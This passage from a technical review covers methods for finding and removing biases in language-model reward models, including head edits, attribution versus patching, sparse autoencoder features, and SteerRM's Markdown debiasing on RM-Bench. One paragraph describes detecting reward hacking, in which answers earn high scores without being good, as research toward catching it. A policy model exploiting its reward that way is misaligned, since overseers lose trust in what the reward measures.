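Shinoda and colleagues also used the edited reward models to label preference data and trained language models on the labels with DPO. Editing GRM raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of a Llama model trained on its labels from 37.5% to 41.9%, slightly above the 40.6% achieved with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. With FsfairX, the rate rose from 37.8% to 39.5%. But FsfairX's labels favoured the longer answer in 63.2% of pairs before the edit and 63.4% after it, and their preference for bold text also grew a little. The improvement with FsfairX therefore did not come from a reduction in these biases, and variation between training runs could explain a difference of this size.

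### Directions taken from a reward model's own mistakes

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) start from cases in which a reward model prefers a flawed answer, whereas the methods so far start from an attribute. With help from two attorneys, they built 784 pairs of legal and compliance answers. Each pair contains a good answer and a language model's rewrite of it, which introduces one flaw but keeps nearly the same length and structure. One rewrite supports sound advice to a tenant with an invented court case, while others reverse the burden of proof or remove necessary caveats. The researchers also added 419 general pairs from an existing benchmark.

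For each kind of flaw that a reward model handled badly, they kept only the training pairs that had fooled it, and averaged the difference between the hidden states of the flawed and the good answer. Three or four such directions span a subspace. If $P$ is the projection onto it, the edit is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

With a single direction, this is the same as nulling. The main novelty is how the researchers choose the directions. They also use values of $\alpha$ from 1.1 to 2.5. For any direction $v$ in the subspace, $w_{\text{new}} \cdot v = (1-\alpha)(w \cdot v)$, so an $\alpha$ above 1 reverses the old preference instead of cancelling it.

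Liu and colleagues tested eight reward models and reported an average gain of 21.1 percentage points on the kinds of flaw they targeted, even though they estimated each direction from only about nine fooled pairs. In pairs testing those flaws, one 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer 46% of the time before the edits and 83% after. On flaws they had not targeted, five models improved and three got slightly worse, by at most 1.9 points. The edits also raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench in seven of the eight models.

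Some of the comparisons, however, make the method look better than they should. Fine-tuning on the same flawed pairs, mixed with general preference data, did much worse, but the researchers froze the reward head and trained for only about 120 to 180 small steps. The comparison of directions has a different problem. A pair counts as fooled precisely when $w \cdot (h_{\text{flawed}} - h_{\text{good}})$ is positive, so the average difference over fooled pairs must point along $w$ to some extent, even if the mistakes have nothing in common. The higher average cosine with $w$ for directions from fooled pairs (0.24, against -0.05 for all pairs) is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' view that fooled pairs isolate what the model rewards. The evidence that the mistakes have something in common comes from the gains on held-out pairs.

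The resulting directions are also harder to interpret than a hedging probe. They overlap substantially with a general style direction (average cosine 0.40), but removing that style direction by itself slightly lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws. For someone scanning for biases, the method shows that a reward model makes a consistent kind of mistake, but it doesn't identify what the model is responding to.

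*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, returns to named attributes and prepares one head edit for each of seven, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. It trains an encoder to measure each attribute from hidden states, then uses the covariance between the hidden state and that measurement as the edit direction. For a yes-or-no attribute, this would again be the difference-of-means direction, so the method extends nulling to attributes that come in degrees. It picks the edits that matter most for a new dataset using the answers and their scores, but no preference labels.

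Across five reward models, accuracy rose by 8.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench and by 18.0 points on a new test of 1,000 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter, less formatted answer. A model that always chose the shorter answer would score perfectly on the second test, so the larger gain may partly reflect a general shift towards shorter answers.

The researchers also used one edited reward model in reinforcement learning, which the work on HARVE did not do. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 274 words per answer before training, 331 after training with the original reward and 285 after training with the edited one. An AI judge rated the answers from the edited run as less sycophantic and slightly better. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model also became less wordy and less sycophantic with the edited reward, and its answers were equally good with either reward.

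## Tracing a score back from the reward head

Nulling changes what the reward head responds to, but it doesn't show how the network produced the hidden state that the head receives. Researchers have tools that trace a text generator's output back through its layers. Nadaf's open-source library, reward-lens, adapts these tools to reward models by working backwards from $w$. Its main result is the mismatch noted earlier between how much a component contributes to a score and how much replacing that component changes the score.

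### From a vocabulary to one direction

A text generator ends in a large matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the final hidden state by this matrix gives each possible next token a number called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. Most tracing tools reuse this matrix. The logit lens applies it to hidden states from earlier layers to show what the network would predict if it stopped there. Direct logit attribution applies it to the output of a single layer or attention head to show which tokens that output promotes.

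A reward model's developers replace this matrix with $w$. Restoring the matrix would give a list of words that the hidden state resembles, but that list would explain little about the score. TransformerLens, the standard software for this kind of work, is designed for models with a vocabulary matrix, so Nadaf wrote new functions that project onto $w$. These functions work well with preference data because the data already comes in pairs to compare.

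### Splitting a score into 65 parts

Each layer of these networks has two components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's state on its own. Both add their output to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, so the last token's final state in a 32-layer model is a sum:

$$h = e + \sum_{\ell=0}^{31} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

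Here $e$ is the embedding, the vector the network starts from for that token, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer $\ell$. Multiplying through by $w$ gives 65 numbers that add up to the projection:

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot e + \sum_{\ell=0}^{31} (w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell)$$

Component attribution computes these numbers for both answers in a pair and subtracts one set from the other. The reward lens, Nadaf's counterpart to the logit lens, gives a running total by projecting the hidden state after each layer onto $w$. Nadaf defines the crystallisation depth as the fraction of the network's depth at which the gap between the two answers' totals first reaches half its final value.

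The parts add up exactly to $w \cdot h$, but the models rescale $h$ just before the head, and Nadaf's projections omit this step. The parts therefore may not add up to the actual score.

A toy three-layer network shows what the numbers mean. Its hidden state has two coordinates and $w = (1, 0)$, so the score is the first coordinate. Layer 1 adds 2 to the second coordinate if the answer is blunt and nothing if it is hedged. Layer 2 adds the second coordinate to the first. Layer 3 adds the amount that brings the first coordinate to 0.5 plus 1.5 times the second.

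| Component | Added to the blunt answer's score | Added to the hedged answer's score | Attribution | Running gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3 | |

The preference crystallises at layer 2, where the running gap passes 1.5. Layer 1 had already detected the hedge, but its output is perpendicular to $w$, so it doesn't show up in the attribution or the running gap. The reward lens shows when a preference appears along $w$, which may be many layers after the network has computed the information behind it.

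### Where the preference appears

Nadaf applied the reward lens to Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Helpfulness, safety and correctness had 200 pairs each, and verbosity had 95. The table shows the average crystallisation depth, its standard deviation across pairs, and the average size of the final gap.

| Pairs | Skywork depth | Skywork gap | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM gap |
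|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, the preference appears only in the last few layers, whatever the pairs test. Nadaf takes this as a sign of a single mechanism near the output, and attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its 19 separate objectives. ArmoRM's depths may have a simpler explanation. The library projects onto the average of those objectives' directions, which only approximates the real score. When the final gap is small, a random fluctuation in an early layer can reach half of it. Correctness has both the smallest gap and the earliest, most variable depth, which fits this explanation.

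Attribution also ranked the last layer's MLP among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs, in both models and for helpfulness, safety and correctness alike. In Skywork, the MLPs in the two layers before it were nearly as prominent. In ArmoRM, the other leading contributors varied more, and for safety they included the MLP in layer 12.

This consistency is a drawback when looking for a bias, because a component that contributes heavily to every preference doesn't indicate which attribute the model is rewarding. Nadaf compared the top ten components for each of the four kinds of pair. Any two lists shared nine or ten entries in Skywork and six to eight in ArmoRM.

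### Concept directions and their slopes

Directions for particular attributes are more informative. Nadaf built six from contrasting examples, using the difference-of-means method for a linear probe, and measured each direction's alignment with $w$ as the cosine of the angle between them. The library also runs a dose-response test. It adds the direction $v$, multiplied by an $\alpha$ between -2 and 2, to the hidden state and fits a line to the resulting changes in score.

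| Concept | Skywork alignment | Skywork slope | ArmoRM alignment | ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | -0.052 | -0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

Skywork's score changed almost perfectly linearly with the dose. This mostly follows from the arithmetic, although Nadaf reads it as strong evidence that the network represents agreement as a linear direction. By default the library adds $v$ at the final layer, where only the rescaling and the linear head remain. Leaving the rescaling aside, the score changes by $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$. Any unit vector, even a random one, would therefore produce a straight line whose slope is its alignment times the length of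 $w$. The Skywork figures fit this closely, since dividing each slope by its alignment gives between 2.8 and 2.95 for all six concepts. The slopes therefore provide almost no information beyond the alignments. Adding $v$ at an earlier layer would be a real test, because the later layers could then transform or cancel it.

The directions also need checking. Hedging and confidence should be near opposites, yet in Skywork both have a positive alignment of about 0.25. Perhaps the positive examples for all six concepts had something else in common, such as greater length or better writing. Nadaf's directions for the four kinds of benchmark pair also overlapped strongly in Skywork, with cosines between 0.53 and 0.92, which fits this explanation. So a positive slope for "agreement" may partly measure a general preference for better or fuller answers.

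### Bias detectors with two examples each

The library includes a bias detector, which scores pairs of answers with and without an attribute and divides the average score difference by the standard deviation of the differences. A positive value of this ratio, known as Cohen's $d$, means the model rewards the attribute.

| Attribute | Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | -1.13 | -0.02 |
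| Confidence | 2 | -2.08 | 2.40 |
| Formatting | 2 | -0.95 | 0.91 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | -5.82 | -11.92 |
| Repetition | 1 | infinite | infinite |

The infinite values are meaningless because a single pair has no variation to divide by. Values from two pairs are hardly better. If the two score differences are -4.95 and -5.05, then $d$ is about -71. Differences of -1 and -9 have the same average but give a $d$ of about -0.88. Nadaf calls these default examples diagnostic rather than statistical and recommends at least 30 pairs per attribute.

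With so few pairs, the detector can't settle the conflict with the concept directions. Skywork appears to reward the agreement direction but penalise sycophancy, and Nadaf suggests that it rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. A badly isolated agreement direction would also explain the numbers. The apparent penalty on confidence is just as uncertain, and Fein and colleagues' much larger tests of newer Skywork models suggest the opposite.

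Other modules have the same weakness or are untested. One looks for failures that occur together, such as deception and sycophancy, by correlating scores from one to three examples each. With two examples, a correlation is always 1 or -1 unless one of the scores is the same for both. Another module estimates which aspects of quality a set of evaluations fails to cover, on the theory that a policy will learn to exploit them. Nadaf proposes testing this module by omitting one aspect from the evaluation and checking whether that aspect deteriorates in training, but has not run the experiment.

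### Aligning learned features with the head

The same projection works for the features of a sparse autoencoder. Substituting the SAE's reconstruction for the hidden state gives

$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + b$$

A feature's alignment with the head here means the dot product $w \cdot d_i$, not the cosine. It is the same for every answer, so researchers can compute it for the whole dictionary without running the reward model again. A feature's contribution to a score is its alignment times its activation strength. For example, a feature for worked calculations with alignment 0.5 and strength 3 adds 1.5 points, while one for apologies with alignment -0.3 and strength 2 subtracts 0.6. If the constants add 0.2, the reconstructed score is 1.1. If the actual score is 1.3, the missing 0.2 comes from the part of the hidden state that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

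Researchers can rank candidate biases this way, but a strongly aligned feature that is almost never active has little influence on ordinary scores. The SAE must also be trained on the state that the head receives, because at an earlier layer $w \cdot d_i$ covers only the part of a feature's influence that later layers leave unchanged. Nadaf's library contains the code for the calculation, but the study does not train an SAE and lists the experiment as future work. The experiment would test, among other things, whether a few features account for most of the reward.

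Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, did carry out the calculation, although on a reconstruction instead of an original reward model. They trained a scoring network to pick out an RLHF-trained model's answer from among answers by its starting model, then fitted an SAE to the state just before the scoring head. To keep reconstruction errors from distorting the score, they replaced the usual sparsity penalty with one for errors along $w$:

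$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(w \cdot h - w \cdot \hat{h})^2$$

One method for finding suspicious features averages each feature's contribution over known examples of reward hacking, in which answers earn high scores without being good. It flags features whose average contribution is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. Detection using these features had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, against 0.58 to 0.79 for a simple threshold on the original reward. The method needs known examples of the hacking, and a reconstructed reward may rely on different features from the real one, since many reward functions can lead to the same behaviour.

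In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) remove the approximation by changing the architecture. They cut a Llama model off at its middle layer, attach an SAE's encoder, and train a head that takes the feature activations as its input. The score is then exactly a weighted sum of the activations, with no reconstruction error. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the dictionary has 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any answer. One feature responds to calculations and programming and has a small positive weight of 0.0008. The researchers keep the encoder fixed but train the layers below it, so a feature's meaning can shift during training, and they sensibly wait until afterwards to name the features. The exact weights don't show why a feature became active, or whether its name describes everything that activates it.

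### Contribution compared with necessity

These calculations divide up a score the network has already produced, whereas activation patching changes the computation. Nadaf ran each model on the preferred answer, replaced one component's output with its output for the rejected answer, let the later layers recompute, and recorded the change in $w \cdot h$. He repeated this for all 64 attention and MLP components to get a second ranking, and the table shows its rank correlation with attribution.

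| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | -0.445 | -0.282 |
| Correctness | -0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | -0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | -0.256 | -0.027 |

If attribution predicted the effects of patching well, the values would be close to 1. For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs ranked highest by attribution, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. But the largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs, at 30.31 and 11.53 points, and the first attention component, at 6.09. For correctness, attention in layers 9 to 14 had the largest patching effects. The documentation for Nadaf's library therefore tells users to explore with attribution and confirm important claims with patching.

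Each correlation comes from a single pair. Patching all components took about 30 minutes per pair on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 10 seconds for attribution, so testing all 695 pairs would have taken about two weeks per model.

The toy network shows why the rankings can differ so much. Replacing layer 1's output with its value for the hedged answer lowers the blunt answer's score by 3, because both later layers depend on it. Doing the same to layer 3 lowers the score by 1, and doing it to layer 2 has no effect, because layer 3 compensates. Patching therefore ranks the layers 1, 3, 2. Attribution ranks them in the reverse order because it measures only direct contributions to the score, and layer 2 makes the largest while layer 1 makes none.

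Nadaf explains the real results in the same way, saying that other paths compensate for the loss of a late MLP while nothing can replace the early layers. But this can't be right for the last MLP, because only the rescaling and the head come after it, so no later component could compensate. Replacing its output at the last token would change $w \cdot h$ by exactly its attribution, 5.60 points, yet Nadaf reports that the late MLPs leading the attribution ranking had patching effects near zero.

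The likely cause is how the patcher handles answers of different lengths. It copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token keeps its original activation. In the final layer, MLP outputs at other tokens can't affect the score, so the patch does nothing, however much the component contributes.

The same procedure probably exaggerates the importance of early layers. It replaces the activation for the twentieth word of one answer with the activation for the twentieth word of the other, which is usually a different word. Doing this in the first layer scrambles the text for every layer above. Replacing the whole preferred answer with the rejected one would lower the score by an average of only 6.4 points for helpfulness pairs, so an effect of 30.31 points looks more like damage to the computation than a measure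 of how the answers differ. Contrast pairs that match token by token would give a fairer comparison.

### Compensation and rescaling in other networks

The evidence for distinguishing contribution from necessity is firmer in text generators. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair for many late heads, but its size varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

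Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were active all along, although the word "repair" suggests a backup that switches on after damage. In four language models judging whether statements were true, they gradually weakened the main signal and measured the contributions of later components. Of the 81 downstream directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly, and 52 of those pushed against the signal. This opposition weakened as the signal did. Layer 3 of the toy network works like this, since it always subtracts whatever layer 2 has added. In a reward model, a component that appears to penalise length could similarly be offsetting an excessive reward for length from an earlier layer.

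Rescaling is another source of disagreement. As with nulling, removing a component usually shrinks the hidden state, and the rescaling then enlarges what is left. Let $q$ be the score without its constant, $c$ the component's contribution, and $s$ and $s'$ the numbers by which the model divides the hidden state before and after the removal. The new score is

$$q' = \frac{s}{s'}\,(q - c)$$

With $q = 4$, $c = 1$ and $s/s' = 1.1$, the score falls to 3.3, a loss of 0.7, whereas attribution predicts a loss of 1. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, while Ahmad and colleagues, studying a narrower task, found that it accounts for at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error directly in the small text generator GPT-2. Attribution missed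 the true direct effect of attention heads by 49% on average, and the error fell to zero after they fine-tuned the model to work without this kind of rescaling.

Attribution patching approximates patching but takes less computation. It multiplies the planned change in a component's output by the gradient of the final output. Unlike component attribution, it accounts for effects through later layers. It would match patching exactly in the toy network, which is linear, but real networks are not. In one text generator, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery (2023)* found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in patching effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions? (2026)* found no significant correlation between estimates and patching effects in a robot-control model. Removing the rescaling from GPT-2 didn't improve the estimates,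 so Baroni and colleagues suspect that other nonlinear steps cause the errors.

### Patches outside the normal range

Patching can put the network into states that no real text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal states for some kind of input fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of one normal state, $(1, 0)$, with the second coordinate of another, $(0, 1)$, gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that some combination of coordinates like this falls outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found states shifted away from the normal ones in practice, including after SAE reconstruction and after patching along a difference of means, the same sort of direction as Nadaf's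 concepts.

A shift perpendicular to $w$ at the reward head does not change the score, but an abnormal state in an earlier layer can activate later parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which adding the difference between two class averages moved an example into the other class. This seemed to confirm that the direction separates the classes, but in one case the change came entirely from a unit that was inactive for every normal example of either class.

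Nadaf's library includes a check based on this work. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average of normal ones, relative to their spread, and flags any distance above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is below a tenth of the original score gap, and pernicious otherwise. Both rules are doubtful. In 4,096 dimensions, the usual version of this distance is about 64 for a typical vector drawn from a normal distribution, so without further scaling a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything. A large effect also doesn't show that a patch is spurious, because replacing an important component should have a large effect. Researchers can avoid the problem by editing the answer's text instead, since the network then computes every activation itself, but the edited text must still be something a model might plausibly write.

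## Sparse features behind a suspected bias

A linear probe represents an attribute by a single direction, and component attribution divides a score among layers that each do many things. SAE features are finer-grained than either. A developer who suspects that a reward model favours Markdown, the markup behind the headings, lists and bold text in chatbot answers, can look for the features that respond to it and switch them off. In SteerRM, Sun and colleagues switched off ten such features and removed roughly a third of the effect of style, with little loss of general accuracy. The evidence for their claim that this requires an SAE is much weaker.

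### A benchmark that crosses content with style

To measure the bias, they used *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,327 prompts about chat, code, math and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the right and wrong answers, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the better writer. The two answers can differ by a single word. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

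Every answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. The reward model compares each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one, and the benchmark sorts the nine comparisons into three groups.

| Right answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
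| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three groups. In 2024, a leading Skywork model chose correctly on only 46.6% of Hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Hard accuracy, however, reflects length as well as Markdown. One of its three cells compares a concise answer with a detailed one, both without Markdown, and another changes length and Markdown together. In the chat domain, concise right answers average 40 tokens and detailed wrong ones 406, so length could have a large effect. The third cell is meant to isolate Markdown but does not always do so. In the safety domain, right answers average 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 without, so GPT-4o apparently deleted more than markup when it produced the plain versions.

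### Choosing ten features

Sun and colleagues built their own contrast pairs to find the features. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions with Markdown answers, then copied each answer without the markup. After filtering out near-duplicates and failed conversions, they kept 500 pairs, divided equally among code, math, reasoning and chat. The wording was supposed to stay identical, but the plain copy in their printed example also drops the text of a heading.

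They used existing SAEs rather than training their own. All six of their main reward models descend from Llama-3.1-8B, and the public collection Llama Scope provides SAEs for every layer of that base model. Each SAE they used has a dictionary of 131,072 features.

For each answer, they averaged every feature's activation strength over the ordinary tokens, leaving out special ones such as end-of-text markers. They subtracted the plain answer's average from the Markdown answer's. A feature's strength $\mu_j$ is the mean of this difference over the 500 pairs, and its instability $\sigma_j$ is how much the difference varies from pair to pair. After rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1, they ranked the features by

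$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar{\mu}_j}{\bar{\sigma}_j + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They kept the ten best features across all the layers they searched, considering only features that were more active with Markdown.

The division raises the scores of features that change consistently across pairs. Suppose one feature rises by 0.25 in every pair, while another rises by 1 in a quarter of the pairs and doesn't change in the rest. Both have a mean increase of 0.25, but the first ranks higher because its increase doesn't vary. The score therefore favours elements that appear in nearly every formatted answer, such as bold text, over those that appear in only some, such as code blocks.

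The reward plays no part in this selection, so it takes an intervention to find out whether the score depends on the chosen features. When the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM encodes the hidden states at the layers that contain chosen features, sets those features to zero, and passes the SAE's reconstruction on to the next layer. If $S$ is the set of chosen features in a layer, the new state is

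$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i - (h - \hat{h})$$

The sum removes the chosen features. As a side effect, the last term discards everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Subtracting only the sum would remove the same features and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

Sun and colleagues edit only the ordinary tokens. The reward head uses the state at the last token, which in chat formats is usually a special marker. The edits therefore affect that state only through the information that later layers carry over from earlier tokens. The procedure adds 10-15% overhead to scoring.

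### Why the search stops at layer 9

The borrowed SAEs were trained on the base model's hidden states, which reward training may have changed. To check, Sun and colleagues ran real user queries through the Skywork model and measured how well each layer's SAE reconstructed the hidden states. In layers 0 to 9, the mean squared error stayed below 0.0041 and the SAEs used 34 to 50 features at a time. Beyond layer 9, the error grew by orders of magnitude, the number of active features fluctuated widely, and scores computed from the reconstructions became unreliable. They conclude that the early layers still process text much as the base model does, while reward training has reshaped the later ones. They searched only layers 0 to 9.

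The paper's appendix gives a reason to doubt this explanation. It reports that the SAEs' error and sparsity on the reward model closely match those on the base model. If the match extends past layer 9, the SAEs also do badly on the base model in those later layers, and reward training isn't the reason. Hidden states also tend to grow from layer to layer, which raises squared error even when relative error stays the same.

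The scan covers 10 of 32 layers. Most of the 100 best candidates were in layers 1 to 3, and Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that networks encode format bias early. Early detection is plausible, because asterisks and hash signs are visible in the tokens. But the search was limited to early layers, so it could not have found later features. The step that converts "this answer has headings" into a higher score may well come later. In the Skywork model that Nadaf studied, preferences appeared along $w$ only in the last few layers.

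The limit matters more for other biases. A base model's dictionary has no entries for anything that reward training created, and a preference that depends on meaning, such as agreement with a false belief, may have no clear feature in the first ten layers. Failing to find a feature for such a bias there would be weak evidence that the reward model lacks the bias.

### What happens to accuracy

The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, in percent, before and after zeroing the ten features chosen for each model.

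| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 |
| AllenAI, from base Llama | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 |
| AllenAI, from chat Llama | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 |
| Tulu | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 |

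Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average and Easy accuracy fell by 5.1. The fall on Easy is mostly a good sign, because the bias had been helping the models pick the right answer there. Normal accuracy, where both answers have the same style, is a better guide to lasting damage, and it fell in all six models, but only by 1.0 point on average. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 42 points to 29, so most of the effect of style remains. Some of the remaining gap is presumably due to length, which SteerRM did not target.

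In the Skywork model, Easy and Hard accuracy moved closer together as the number of zeroed features rose from 5 to 50, while Normal accuracy stayed between 74.0% and 74.9%. Average accuracy peaked at 30 features.

The method also works on a 2-billion-parameter reward model built on Google's Gemma, another model with public SAEs. Hard accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8%, Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 83.3%, and Normal accuracy barely changed.

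A test on politeness is less convincing. Sun and colleagues took 200 plain-text math and code comparisons and had GPT-4.1 mini insert phrases such as "glad to help" into the wrong answers. The Skywork model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and zeroing politeness features brought it to 66.0%. The drop and the recovery amount to only nine and ten comparisons. Without the modified model's accuracy on the original answers, it is also hard to tell whether zeroing the features removed a preference for politeness or made the model slightly better overall.

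### Borrowed features and subtracted averages

The six models share a base, so features found in one might work in another. Sun and colleagues zeroed the Skywork model's ten features in the other five. Hard accuracy rose in all five, by 1.3 to 28.4 points. URM had the best result, with 72.7% on Easy, 72.6% on Normal and 67.9% on Hard, so style had little effect on its accuracy. But URM is a fine-tuned version of the Skywork model, so the transfer isn't surprising. Tulu, which has a separate training history, did much worse. Its Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, and its Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%.

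Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler edit without an SAE. At each target layer, they computed the average difference $d_\ell$ between the hidden states of Markdown and plain answers and subtracted it from every hidden state. The Skywork model's accuracy fell to 20.8% on Easy and 54.0% on Normal but rose to 81.5% on Hard. Average accuracy across the six models ranged from 47.6% to 59.5%. They conclude that format and content are entangled in the hidden states and that effective debiasing needs sparse features.

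A rough calculation helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose that the right answer's lead over the wrong one, when styles match, varies from prompt to prompt along a normal curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1. A more favoured style adds a bonus $s$. Then

$$\text{Normal} = \Phi(m), \qquad \text{Easy} = \Phi(m+s), \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi(m-s)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Normal accuracy gives $m$, and the distance between Easy and Hard gives $s$.

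| Model and edit | Lead from content, $m$ | Bonus for style, $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, unedited | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Skywork, ten features zeroed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Skywork, averages subtracted | 0.10 | -0.85 |
| Tulu, unedited | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Tulu, its own ten features zeroed | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Tulu, Skywork's ten features zeroed | 0.34 | -0.10 |

Zeroing Skywork's features in Tulu removed the style bonus and about half of the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Losing the style shortcut therefore explains only part of the drop on Easy. A list of features found in one reward model needs testing before anyone uses it in another, even when both were trained from the same base model.

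Subtracting averages destroyed most of the content signal and replaced the style bonus with a larger penalty. This is weak evidence about linear methods in general, because the edit differs from nulling in almost every respect. Unlike nulling, it subtracts the same vector from every answer, including plain ones with no Markdown. If it were applied to the final hidden state, and ignoring rescaling, it would lower every score by the same amount, $w \cdot d$, and change no rankings. Its effects here must come from how later layers react to shifted states.

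The shift was probably also far too large. The average difference at layer 5 already includes whatever layers 0 to 4 contributed. If layer 0 produced a shift of 1 that persisted unchanged, subtracting the measured difference at all ten layers would remove a total of 10. States pushed that far from normal could disrupt the rest of the network even if format and content were not entangled.

Results from editing the last layer suggest that an SAE is not essential. Fein and colleagues nulled three directions there and lost less than a point of general accuracy. In HARVE, Liu and colleagues edited the reward head of the same Skywork model. With RM-Bench's four domains weighted equally, as in SteerRM, Hard accuracy rose from 48.6% to 57.9%, about the same gain as SteerRM's. However, HARVE's directions came from flawed legal answers rather than from Markdown, and the strength of the edit was tuned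 partly on RM-Bench. Liu and colleagues did not test Easy or Normal, so the effect on the rest of the benchmark is unknown. A like-for-like comparison would involve using Sun and colleagues' 500 pairs, nulling one Markdown direction at the last layer, and reporting accuracy on Easy, Normal and Hard.

BiasReducer provides another reason for doubt. Liu and colleagues used an SAE-style network to detect attributes in the final hidden state, then edited the reward head. Editing with each detected attribute's own dictionary direction $d_i$ improved Hard accuracy by 0.5 points on average, while editing with the covariance direction described earlier improved it by 6.2. A direction that helps rebuild a hidden state is not necessarily the best one to remove. An ordinary SAE also detected the attributes poorly. In new data, its best-matching features had an average correlation of 0.26 with attributes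 such as length, compared with 0.55 when training included examples of those attributes.

### Could the reconstruction explain the gain?

SteerRM zeroes features and also replaces hidden states with imperfect SAE reconstructions, so some of its effect might come from the reconstruction. The obvious control is to run the SAEs without zeroing anything and measure accuracy again. Sun and colleagues report only that reconstruction moves the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. Shifts of that size could change which answer scores higher in many close pairs, or in very few if the errors are similar for both answers.

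They also repeated the search on the Skywork model with different numbers of contrast pairs, which provides a partial substitute. The last three columns show changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Contrast pairs | Features shared with the default ten | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | -8.1 | -4.6 | +0.8 |
| 100 | 6 | -0.9 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| 500 | 10 | -5.0 | -0.8 | +9.2 |
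| 1,000 | 9 | -4.7 | -0.9 | +6.8 |

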